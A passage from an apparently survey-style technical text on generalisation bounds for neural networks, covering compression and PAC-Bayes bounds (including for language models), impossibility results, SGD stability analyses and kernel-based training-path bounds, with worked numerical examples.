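Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part. They illustrate this with a learner that is correct everywhere except at the exact opposites of its training examples. Suppose the inputs are strings of 1,000 random bits and the label records whether more than half of them are ones. Reversing every bit and label in the training set gives another typical dataset, on which the learner trained on the original set is always wrong, so uniform convergence fails. Now suppose Q discards the first 30 bits of every training example and redraws them at random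 for each new input. Q rarely reproduces the exact opposite of a training example, so the reversed dataset no longer makes uniform convergence fail. For 50,000 training examples, their theorem then bounds the learner's average gap by about 0.24%.

Their second example is the minimum-norm fit in linear regression with noise of variance σ². When overfitting is benign, the true gap of this fit tends to σ², but they proved that no uniform convergence bound can get below 1.5σ². For Q they took the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence holds for these fits, but the two remaining parts do not vanish and need their own analysis. Adding them recovers the result of Bartlett and colleagues. (Negrea and colleagues first claimed this under weaker conditions and corrected the claim after Alexander Tsigler found an error.)

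Noisy labels cause a simpler problem for any bound on the gap. If even the best classifier has an error rate of q, an interpolant has zero training error and a true error of at least q. Its gap is therefore at least q, so no bound on it can shrink to zero on noisy data, however large the training set. Such a bound can still be useful, since a guarantee of 6% is informative when q is 5%, so Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far in concluding that these bounds must be vacuous.

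Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, would make uniform convergence bounds useful, but it would not help in their linear example. Raising every training score to a given level using only the noise takes an eighth of the squared weight length needed using only the signal. A penalty on squared length therefore favours nearly the same direction that gradient descent found, and the classifier still fails on the reversed data.

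### Charging each network for its description

Another kind of bound gives each function its own allowance instead of one allowance for the whole class. Before seeing the data, we assign every function h a prior weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. For a single fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality says that the training error falls short of the true error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). We allow function h a failure probability of δP(h) and solve for t. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every function satisfies

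true error of h ≤ training error of h + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

A natural prior comes from a code that assigns each function a string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. If the string for h has length K, we can set P(h) to 2^(−K), and ln(1/P(h)) becomes K ln 2. The result is called the Occam bound, and it gives a better guarantee to networks with shorter descriptions. Its size depends on how compressible the trained network is, not on how many other functions the architecture can express.

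The table gives the allowance for 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05.

| Description of the network | Length in bits | Largest generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely compressed | 1,400 | 0.10 |
| Compressed | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| Any function that fits typical random labels in ten classes | at least about 166,000 | at least 1.07 |
| A million weights at 4 bits each | 4,000,000 | 5.3 |
| A million weights at 32 bits each | 32,000,000 | 14.9 |

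Storing the raw weights gives a useless bound, as counting them did. But if someone can compress the network to 10,000 bits without raising its training error, its true error exceeds its training error by at most 26 points. The third row shows that in the random-label experiment the bound becomes vacuous, as it should, because a network that has memorised random labels has no short description. The bound can still be useful for a network with the same architecture that learned the true labels.

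PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q around the trained weights. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to the prior P, which measures how far the two distributions differ. If many nearby weights work equally well, the description need not specify one of them exactly, so it takes fewer bits.

The choice of prior matters even in a small problem such as choosing a prompt for a language model. If all prompts are equally likely, a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits to specify. With 100 test questions, the bound then allows a gap of 2.3 between measured and true error, although an error rate can't exceed 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) argues that such uninformative priors can make the bound vacuous, and that priors reflecting the structure of the data can tighten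 it.

### The best bounds so far

According to the survey by Nagarajan and Kolter, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound on MNIST in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues obtained one on ImageNet in 2019. Neither bound applies to the original trained network. Dziugaite and Roy's bound is for a network with random weights, further optimised to obtain the bound, and Zhou and colleagues' network was also compressed.

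For image classifiers, Valle-Pérez and Louis instead use a bound whose penalty depends on the probability that random weights fit all the training labels. The penalty is small if many settings of the weights fit the labels. They proved that this bound is optimal up to a constant factor for very large training sets, provided that the error falls as a power of the training set size. Its values were non-vacuous and a reasonable guide to the actual error.

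For language models, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. This loss has no upper limit, so the bound needs a modified form. Finzi and colleagues derived one in 2025 for a model whose predictions are slightly smoothed:

true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

V is the size of the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is approximately K ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. Finzi and colleagues computed K by rounding the trained weights to about 4 bits each. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per weight to make the best use of computing power. At that ratio, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 4 bits per weight gives C = 0.14 and an allowance of 2.0 + 0.37Σ. One bit per weight would give an allowance of 0.64 + 0.19Σ. For comparison, a model that gave every token the same probability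 would have a loss of 10.8.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reached about 1 bit per weight by describing how to retrain the network instead of describing its weights. The network to be described is called the student, and a second model, the teacher, is trained on real data. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of possible training batches from its own predictions. A rule uses the teacher to select one, so that the selected batch is a fair sample from the teacher's predictions, and the student trains on it. The description records only the batch's number, which anyone with the student's initial weights and random seed can use to regenerate the batch and repeat the step. Each step adds roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, so the description grows only where their predictions differ, and not with the number of weights or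 the randomness of the text.

The resulting bound was tighter than one for an idealised method that rounded weights to 4 bits and was assumed to lose no accuracy. It also improved as models grew. At 20 training tokens per weight, the description length per weight fell as a power of model size, and if this trend continues, the bound on the generalisation gap goes to zero. When Qiu and colleagues held the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, larger models again had better bounds. Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. A model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens had its best bound after about one pass. After that, the description length grew faster than the training loss fell, so the bound predicted gradual overfitting.

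The guarantee covers the student, a copy trained on the teacher's samples, but not the teacher. Computing the description length also requires running the student's training, whereas rounding works on any finished network. The length can only grow during training, even if the network later forgets some of what it learned.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same approach to language models trained further on tasks with checkable answers. The description covers only the change from the pretrained model, so a small update can have a short description even in a model with billions of weights.

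### Are these bounds enough?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds, which are decades old, already explain the supposed mysteries of deep learning, including benign overfitting, double descent and the success of very large networks, so understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalisation. The classical theory seemed to fail because it penalised a model for being able to fit noise. Wilson says a model should be able to represent almost anything but prefer simple solutions among those that fit the data, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

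Wilson shows by example that this behaviour does not require a neural network. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, can fit pure noise exactly and still give a sensible curve for structured data. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical method, reproduces the random-label results on CIFAR-10. In a comparison of polynomials, a penalised 15th-degree polynomial matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every training set size. Wilson accepts that deep learning is distinctive in other ways, such as learning its own features.

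To compute the bound, one trains a network with any optimiser, measures its training error, compresses the trained network and puts the file size into the formula. The bound applies however the network was found, but it does not explain why training finds a network that compresses well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these bounds are tight only when functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the data. This is compatible with Wilson's point that any prior gives a valid bound, since a poor prior gives a loose one. The bounds' success on real text and images is good evidence that the assumption holds for such data, though it would fail for random labels.

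### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues proved limits that apply to every bound of a given type. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all data distributions. Their first result concerns bounds computed only from the training set, the learned function and the hypothesis class.

Suppose a network can fit every possible two-class labelling of 70,000 images, and training uses a random half of them. One algorithm always returns the true labelling, so its true error is zero. Another returns a random labelling that agrees with the training data. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, so its true error is at least about 25%. If the true labelling is itself random, then under both algorithms the learned function is equally likely to be any labelling that fits the training data. A formula that uses only the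 training set and the learned function therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and in at least one of them its estimate of the true error must often be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points. The theorem shows that, in general, when n is at most half the VC dimension, no such formula can be reliably accurate to better than about 12.5 points.

The example suggests that the formula should take a full description of the algorithm as an input. If we know that an algorithm always returns the same function, for instance, we can use its training error as an excellent estimate of its true error. But the second result shows that, even with this description, no bound can be tight on all distributions for an algorithm that learns some parts of a sufficiently rich class well.

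Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with labels that are weighted sums of the input variables modulo 11. Any two different functions of this kind agree on only one input in eleven, so a learned function has a true error of either 0 or about 91%. Suppose an algorithm prefers a particular family of these functions and is trained on fewer examples than there are input variables. If the true function is in the family, the algorithm may find it, but if not, some function in the family may still fit the examples by chance and have an error of about 91%. The training set can look the same in both cases. Even with complete knowledge of the algorithm, any estimate of the true error is off by at least about 45 percentage points more than 40% of the time, which is little better than choosing between 0 and 91% at random.

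A tight bound must therefore specify the distributions it is meant for, or assume something about the algorithm that prevents it from learning such rich classes. Gastpar and colleagues recommend studying specific combinations of algorithms and distributions. They acknowledge that others may define overparameterisation differently, or may not care whether a bound is tight everywhere. The theorems do not rule out a tight bound for a particular network on a particular dataset. Occam bounds hold for every algorithm and distribution, but are loose whenever the solution does not compress.

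### What knowledge of the algorithm adds

A short description and a low training error are enough to certify a trained network, without any theory of the optimiser. Knowing the training procedure can still help to find that description. Prequential coding, for example, records the choices that guided training instead of the weights it produced.

Predicting the test error before training requires taking the algorithm into account. Liu and colleagues trained the same ResNet18 from two starting points. It fitted all of CIFAR-10 from both, but generalised much worse from the one where it had already memorised random labels. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the data must allow for the worse result in both runs. An Occam bound could distinguish the two runs, but only after training, and only if the better network also compressed better. Explaining in advance why one run would end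 at a worse interpolant requires an account of how SGD moves from each starting point.

Such an account must also include the data, because the second theorem of Gastpar and colleagues shows that a guarantee based on the algorithm alone cannot be tight if the algorithm learns a rich enough class. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as one alternative. Stability measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes, so it does not require a guarantee for every function in a class.

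## Bounds from algorithmic stability

An algorithmically stable training procedure cannot memorise individual examples, because the trained model's output on a memorised example depends on whether that example was in the training set. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses stability to bound the generalisation gap.

### Why stable training generalises

Let A(S) be the model that algorithm A returns on the training set S, and let f(w; z) be the loss of model w on example z. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant ε if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for any example z at all,

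|f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)| ≤ ε

For a randomised algorithm such as SGD, both losses are averages over its random choices.

The proof that stability limits the gap takes a few lines. Draw a training set S of n examples and one extra example z′ from the same distribution, and let Sᵢ be S with its i-th example zᵢ replaced by z′. Since z′ plays no part in training A(S), the expected true loss is the average of f(A(S); z′). The expected training loss on example i is the average of f(A(S); zᵢ). But zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping their names leaves this average unchanged, and it equals the average of f(A(Sᵢ); z′). Therefore

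expected gap = average over i of E[ f(A(S); z′) − f(A(Sᵢ); z′) ]

Each term is the difference in loss, on the same test example, between two models whose training sets differ in one example. Uniform stability keeps every term between −ε and ε, so the expected generalisation gap is at most ε in absolute value.

For example, suppose the model is a single number, the average of n labels between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. Replacing one label moves the average by at most 1/n and changes the loss on any example by at most 2/n, so the expected gap is at most 2/n. The expected gap is exactly 2σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the labels. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the gap is 1/(2n), a quarter of the bound.

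This argument covers the average gap over many training sets, while a user has only one. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, but its stability term is of order ε√(n ln(1/δ)). With 50,000 examples the factor √n is about 224, which makes the bound useless unless ε is tiny. Later work reduced √n to ln n, or about 11. In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed this factor as well. For losses between 0 and M, they proved that

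gap ≤ C ( ε ln(1/δ) + M √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

where C is a constant. They also proved that, apart from the constant, no better bound holds for every uniformly stable algorithm.

### SGD on two nearly identical datasets

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that SGD is uniformly stable if it does not train for too long. Their simplest theorem assumes that the loss on each example is convex in the weights, with gradient norm at most L and curvature at most β.

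The stability argument compares two runs of SGD, with one example per step, on datasets that differ in a single example. Both runs use the same initial weights and the same random order. At each step, the runs either process the same example or process the one example that differs between the datasets.

- With probability 1 − 1/n, SGD draws an example that both datasets share. Both runs then take a gradient step on the same convex function, and this cannot move them apart if the step size is at most 2/β. With one weight and the loss ½sx², for instance, the step multiplies the distance between the runs by |1 − ηs|, which is at most 1 when s is between 0 and β.
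- With probability 1/n, SGD draws the example that differs. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, but each has length at most L, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.

The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step. A distance of d between the weights changes the loss on any example by at most Ld, which gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes)

For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, we can take L = 1. With a step size of 0.01, 50,000 examples and ten epochs, SGD takes 500,000 steps and the step sizes add up to 5,000, so the bound is 2 × 5,000/50,000 = 0.2. For comparison, a logistic model with all weights at zero has a loss of 0.69. With ten times as much data and the same step size and number of epochs, the bound is still 0.2, because the number of steps also grows tenfold. The bound improves with more data only if the step size or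 the number of epochs falls.

Shorter training leaves the training loss higher. Hardt and colleagues balanced this effect against the stability bound for a model that averages the weights over all T steps, which halves the bound. With the best step size, the model's expected true loss exceeds the smallest achievable training loss by at most (DL/√n) √(2 + n/T), where D is the distance from the initial weights to the minimum. Many passes over the data therefore do not weaken this guarantee if the step size is reduced to match.

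Adding a penalty of ½μ‖w‖² on the weights makes the bound independent of training time, because each step on an example the two runs share now brings their weights closer together. The bound becomes 2L²/(μn), where L now includes the gradient of the penalty. With μ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, it is about 0.005 for the logistic model.

Hardt and colleagues left open whether momentum preserves stability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) proves that it does, even over many passes through the data, when the loss is convex and has bounded curvature. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a close relative, can be exponentially unstable under the same conditions on the loss.

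### What breaks without convexity

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can push the two runs apart. Near the top of a hill with loss −½βx², each step multiplies their distance by 1 + ηβ. Over a whole run, the distance can grow by a factor of up to

exp(β × sum of the step sizes)

In the worked example, even β = 1 gives e^5,000, a number with 2,172 digits. Real networks often have much higher curvature. In the edge-of-stability experiments, the sharpness rose to about 200 at this step size.

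To get a useful bound, Hardt and colleagues let the step size shrink like c/t, where t counts the steps. The step sizes then add up to only about c ln T, so the factor is about T^(βc), a power of T instead of an exponential. They also used the fact that SGD takes a while to reach the example that differs. The chance that it does so in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and until then the two runs are identical. By the time they separate, the steps are already small. For losses between 0 and 1, choosing the best t₀ gives

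ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1))

For L = β = c = 1 and the same 500,000 steps, the bound is 0.04. Raising β to 10 increases it to 3.6, which is vacuous.

Steps this small also limit what training can achieve. With c = 1, the step size is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.000002 at the end, and the step sizes add up to 13.7 instead of 5,000. Full-batch gradient descent uses the differing example from its first step, so there is no initial period in which the two training runs are identical. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability bound for it without convexity.

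Their experiments suggest that the exponential growth rarely happens. They trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example, including convolutional networks on images and a recurrent network on text. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. Halving the step size typically halved the generalisation gap. In AlexNet, the distance grew much faster when the substituted image came at the start of each epoch than when it came at the end, which supports the role of the delay in the proof.

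### Wide and homogeneous networks

One way to allow larger steps is to show that the loss is almost convex. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², where f is the network's output, the Hessian is

∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y) ∇²f

The first term never contributes negative curvature. The second can, but in a network of width m with smooth activations, ∇²f shrinks like 1/√m near the initial weights, so the growth factor becomes roughly exp((sum of the step sizes)/√m). If the step sizes add up to 5,000 and all constants are 1, a width of about 25 million keeps this factor to a harmless 2.7 or so.

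Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* that stability proofs of this kind give an excess loss (the true loss minus the smallest possible true loss) of order 1/√n for regression with one hidden layer and smooth activations. Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, proved uniform stability for an optimiser that rescales each step by an estimate of the curvature. The bounds apply to deep, smooth networks and improve with width.

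For classification with the logistic loss, earlier stability proofs reached a faster rate of 1/(γ²n), where γ is the margin with which the network's linear approximation at initialisation can separate the two classes. For networks with L layers, the bound gained a factor that grows exponentially with L, and the proofs did not cover ReLU units, whose gradients are discontinuous. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proved a rate of L⁶/(γ²n) for deep ReLU networks, up to logarithmic factors. Its proof uses uniform convergence over the functions that training can reach, rather than stability. It shows that gradient descent stays in a small region around the initial weights, then bounds how well the networks in that region could fit random labels.

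The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, with inputs of length 1, labels separable with margin γ, fixed output weights and a width of at least order L¹⁶/γ⁸. For three layers and γ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the required width is about 4 × 10¹⁵ units per layer, and the bound falls below 1 only after about 73,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues also proved their own result without stability, showing that sufficiently wide, smooth deep networks stay close to a kernel method and achieve its optimal rates for regression. All these proofs rely on the weights staying near their initial values, so they share the limits of the kernel regime.

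Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, avoid this restriction by tracking only the direction of the weights, which determines the predicted classes of a homogeneous network. If the network has order H, a step of size η turns the direction about as much as a step of size

η ‖w‖^(H−2)

would if the weights had length 1. Their main theorem uses the loss max(0, −y f(x)), which is zero for a correctly classified example and grows with the size of a wrong score. Each small enough step on a misclassified example shortens the weights. For H = 3, if the length shrinks like 1/√t, steps of order 1/√t turn the direction only as fast as steps of order 1/t would at length 1. The direction then meets the condition that Hardt and colleagues required, although the actual steps are much larger. In an experiment with a ResNet-18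 on CIFAR-10, steps of order 1/√t trained faster than steps of order 1/t and reached higher accuracy.

The theorem also assumes that there are two classes, that H is above 2, and that the labels are noisy, so that even the best weights of length 1 have a positive true loss. The loss must have bounded gradients and be close to a function of bounded curvature, which allows for the kinks of ReLU units. The most restrictive assumption is that the training loss, measured at length 1, never falls below half of the smallest possible true loss. This rules out interpolants, and Ma and colleagues show that some such condition is unavoidable, because the gap cannot vanish below that level. The mechanism also needs the weights to shrink, but they grow when a network fits its data under the logistic loss.

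The bound grows like T^(m₁/(m₁+1))/n, where m₁ depends on the curvature and the range of the loss. Ma and colleagues give a small example with a loss between 1 and 2.83, for which m₁ is about 34 if the constant related to the step size is 1. With 50,000 training examples, the bound is about 0.9 after one epoch and about 8 after ten. The theorem therefore applies to training for several epochs, but with these constants it guarantees little after the first.

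### Convex problems in which training overfits

The convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues also assumes that the loss has bounded curvature. The loss |x| violates this because it has a kink at zero. If two runs are at 0.001 and −0.001, one gradient step of size 0.01 moves them to −0.009 and 0.009, nine times as far apart.

Bassily and colleagues showed in 2020 how large this effect can be when there are many weights. For almost every example in their construction, the loss is the largest weight, or zero if no weight is positive. One rare example has a loss that falls very slightly as any weight increases. If the training set lacks the rare example, gradient descent starts at zero and never moves. If the training set contains it, the first step makes every weight slightly positive, and each later step lowers the largest weight to about −η. After T steps, T weights are near −η, so the two runs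 are about η√T apart. For η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this distance is about 1. With 50,000 examples and a loss of bounded curvature, it would be at most 0.004.

All the solutions in this example have the same true loss, so the instability does no harm. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, combined it with a second construction in which some solutions are bad. There each example is a long list of random bits z, and the loss is Σₖ zₖwₖ². If the list is long enough, some bit is zero in every training example. Putting a weight of 1 on that bit costs nothing in training but ½ on average on new data. They proved that full-batch gradient descent can be steered to such solutions, with an excess loss of at least order

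η√T + 1/(ηT)

With η = 1/√T, the first term is constant, and gradient descent overfits no matter how many steps it takes. It needs on the order of 10⁸ steps to come within 0.01 of the best loss, compared with 10⁴ for SGD that uses each example once. Adding a penalty on the squared weights does not remove this difference. The original construction needs more than 2ⁿ weights for n examples, but Livni reduced this in 2024 to a number proportional to n.

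A single pass of SGD is as unstable as gradient descent in the example of Bassily and colleagues, yet it always generalises well in convex problems. This is because each step uses an example SGD has not seen before, whose gradient is on average the gradient of the true loss. Stability guarantees a small generalisation gap, but an algorithm can reach a low true loss without it.

*Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that SGD can overfit on its second pass through the training data. With a step size of order 1/√n, one pass over n examples gives the best possible excess population loss, which is of order 1/√n. The paper constructs convex problems in which a second pass raises this excess loss to a constant. During the first pass, the weights cannot depend on examples that SGD has yet to reach.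 Afterwards they can encode the entire training set, and later gradients can steer them to a solution that overfits that particular set.

From the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess loss is again of order η√T + 1/(ηT), which matches the stability bounds. Ignoring constants, this sum is about 0.075 after ten passes over 50,000 examples, even at the best step size, compared with an excess loss of about 0.0045 after one pass. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open what happens for losses of bounded curvature, and whether linear predictors with small weights can overfit in the same way.

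Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a convex problem with six times as many weights as examples. With probability at least one half, every setting of the weights whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has constant excess loss. Guess and Check would fail on this problem, while one pass of SGD succeeds because its training loss never gets that close to the minimum.

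The same construction shows that long training can hurt gradient descent even with tiny steps. Burla and Livni proved a lower bound of order √(ηT/n^1.5) on the excess loss, while the best upper bound on the gap is of order η√T + ηT/n. For 50,000 examples and ηT = 10,000, the lower bound is about 0.03 and the term ηT/n is 0.2, ignoring constants.

These worst cases, which were designed to make training fail, show that convexity and a standard optimiser are not enough for a guarantee. Ordinary data may not cause the same problem.

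### The labels and on-average stability

Uniform stability has a more basic limitation for overparameterised networks. It is a worst case over all datasets, so it is the same for true and random labels, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. Like a bound computed only from the architecture, a uniform stability bound must therefore be large enough to cover the generalisation gap on random labels. It follows that no procedure that can fit arbitrary labels perfectly is uniformly stable. Hardt and Recht accept this objection in their textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and conclude that uniform stability cannot explain why large deep models generalise.

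The usual reply is to replace the worst case with an average, as the identity in the proof above does. It shows that the expected gap equals the average rise in the loss on a training example when the network is retrained with another example in its place. An interpolating network has zero training error, so its expected gap in error rate is the probability that it mislabels an image after that image is replaced in the training set. This is 90% for random labels in ten classes and can be small for true labels. On-average stability therefore distinguishes random labels from true ones, but because it equals the gap, it does not yet bound it. A bound must estimate, without retraining the network, the effect of replacing an example.

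Lei and Ying showed in 2020 how to do this for convex losses, by replacing the largest possible gradient length L with the lengths that occur in training. If a loss is never negative and its curvature is at most β, its gradient has length at most √(2β × loss). Examples that the model fits well therefore barely separate the two runs. In the worked example, if β = 1 and the average training loss is 0.005 throughout, the typical gradient has length at most 0.1 instead of 1, and the bound on the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.02. With random labels, both the loss and the bound would stay higher. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* also gives faster rates when the noise is low, and *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) extends on-average stability to optimisers that multiply the gradient by a fixed matrix.

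For non-convex losses, Kuzborskij and Lampert proposed a data-dependent bound in 2018 that uses the curvature of the loss at the initial weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) objects that this bound holds only if training uses each example at most once, and argues that a bound has to include the dataset and its interaction with the architecture. Its own stability bound depends on how well the gradients of different examples agree. If they mostly point the same way, removing one example barely changes the direction in which the weights move. With random labels, the gradients agree less, so each example has more influence on the weights.

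Averaging does not stop two runs from separating on a non-convex loss, so the restriction on step sizes remains. Ma and colleagues also proved an on-average version of their theorem that does not require bounded gradients. In their small example, this version raises the number of steps for which the gap vanishes from about n^1.03 to about n^1.04. For 50,000 examples, that is an increase from about 1.4 to about 1.6 passes over the data.

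## Bounds from following the training path

A stability bound compares two training runs on slightly different data, but other arguments follow a single run. Some solve the equations of training and calculate the test error from the solution. Others sum the gradients during training, or bound the largest generalisation gap at any point along the training path. All of them consider only the networks that training is likely to reach, which is a much smaller set than the architecture can express.

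### Solving the dynamics in the kernel regime

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. The inputs have length 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1. If the network is wide enough, it stays in the kernel regime, and its neural tangent kernel on the training inputs is a fixed table:

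H_ij = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π

The closed form for linear regression then gives the total distance that the weights move. If the initial outputs are close to zero, this distance is √(yᵀH⁻¹y), where y is the list of labels. The trained network therefore lies in a small ball around the initial weights, and uniform convergence has to cover only that ball. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its best function can match random signs on the training inputs. For the networks in the ball it is at most about √(yᵀH⁻¹y/2n), which leads to

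true loss ≤ √( 2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n ) + a term of order √( ln(n/λ₀δ) / n )

Here λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For labels of ±1, the same bound holds for the error rate.

Unlike the classical bounds, this one depends on the labels. Let vᵢ be the eigenvectors of H and λᵢ its eigenvalues. Then

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)² / λᵢ

Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues give a small sum. Gradient descent also learns them quickly, because the error shrinks fastest along those eigenvectors. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. This explains why networks take longer to fit random labels and why the bound is larger for them.

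Every diagonal entry of H is ½, so its eigenvalues λᵢ average ½. For random labels of ±1, the mean of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λᵢ, which is at least 2n. The main term of the bound is then about 2 or more, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. Arora and colleagues proved that if yᵢ = β·xᵢ with β of length 1, then √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3 for any number of examples. The main term is then at most 0.042 for 10,000 examples.

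This bound can be computed without training the network, since H and y come from the data, and it does not grow with width. But the network must be extremely wide. A theorem on training speed in the same paper requires a width of at least order n⁷, which is 10²¹ units for 1,000 examples, ignoring other factors. The bound is also weak when labels are noisy. If each label flips with probability q, the calculation above shows that the main term is at least about 4√(q(1 − q)), which is 0.87 when 5% of labels are flipped and exceeds 1 at about 7%.

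### Learned features can need fewer examples

A network in the kernel regime does not learn features, and on some tasks it therefore needs many more examples than a network that does. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions and the label is g(θ*·x) plus noise, where θ* is a single unknown direction. We can write g(z) as a sum of Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. Let s be the lowest nonzero degree in the sum, and let p be a higher degree whose term also makes up a sizeable part of g.

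A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n functions K(x, xᵢ), one for each training input, and the labels affect only the weights. As the direction θ* varies, the degree-p parts of the target span a space of about d^p/p! dimensions. A kernel chosen without knowledge of θ* can capture a typical target only if n is a sizeable fraction of that number, so it needs on the order of d^p examples.

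A network that can learn features only has to find the direction θ*, because once θ is close to θ*, learning g is a regression on a single variable. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem that Bietti and colleagues proved in 2022 for a two-layer network whose hidden units all share one trainable direction θ. At a random start, θ·θ* is about 1/√d, and the gradient pulls θ towards θ* with a strength of order d^(−(s−1)/2). The random error in the gradient is of order √(d/n), so the pull is stronger than the error once n exceeds order d^s. For s of at least 3, a fixed weight penalty and no more than about d hidden units, the theorem guarantees that order d^s examples suffice, up to logarithms, from about half of all random starts.

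For s = 3 and p = 6, doubling the number of inputs multiplies the examples the network needs by 8 and those a fixed kernel needs by 64.

Chen and colleagues also calculated their own bound on the generalisation gap for this network, and report that it vanishes once n exceeds order d^(s/2+2), or d^3.5 in the example. However, the calculation needs a weight penalty well below 1/√d, and with a penalty that small, the theorem of Bietti and colleagues requires more than d^(s+2) examples, or d⁵. Together, the two results prove an advantage over fixed kernels only when p is above s + 2.

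### The loss-path kernel

The bound in that example comes from a method that works for networks of any width. Under gradient flow, the weights move against the average gradient of the training examples z₁, …, zₙ. By the chain rule, the loss ℓ on any example z, whether or not it is in the training set, changes at the rate

−(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w; z)·∇ℓ(w; zᵢ)

Adding this up from time 0 to time T gives

ℓ(w_T; z) = ℓ(w₀; z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K_T(z, zᵢ)

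K_T(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(w_t; z)·∇ℓ(w_t; z′) dt

*Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the loss-path kernel, K_T, which is large for two examples whose gradients pointed the same way for much of training. An exact equation expresses the loss of any differentiable network as a kernel method using this kernel, and good bounds exist for kernel methods.

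The kernel depends on the training set, so the 2023 bound covers every kernel that some training set could have produced. Chen and colleagues could not compute the largest of these kernels, so they estimated it by training on up to 100 further datasets. For a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1 and 7, they report a value of 0.03 for the bound, compared with 1.44 for a kernel-regime bound and 140.7 for a norm-based bound.

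The comparison is impressive, but 0.03 is not a guaranteed bound, because it relies on a maximum over a finite sample of training sets. A statistical extrapolation suggested that the true maximum is not much larger. The figure must also omit the theorem's allowance for an unlucky training set, 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n), since that term alone is about 0.13 for 1,000 examples and 95% confidence. With it, the bound is at least 0.16, still far below 1.

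The 2025 paper removes the need for extra datasets. Gradient flow on two training sets that differ in one example produces similar weights for a limited time, so the kernels from different training sets are also similar, and the kernel from the actual run can stand in for the others. The main term of the resulting bound is

Γ = 2 √( (L(w₀) − L(w_T)) × G / n )

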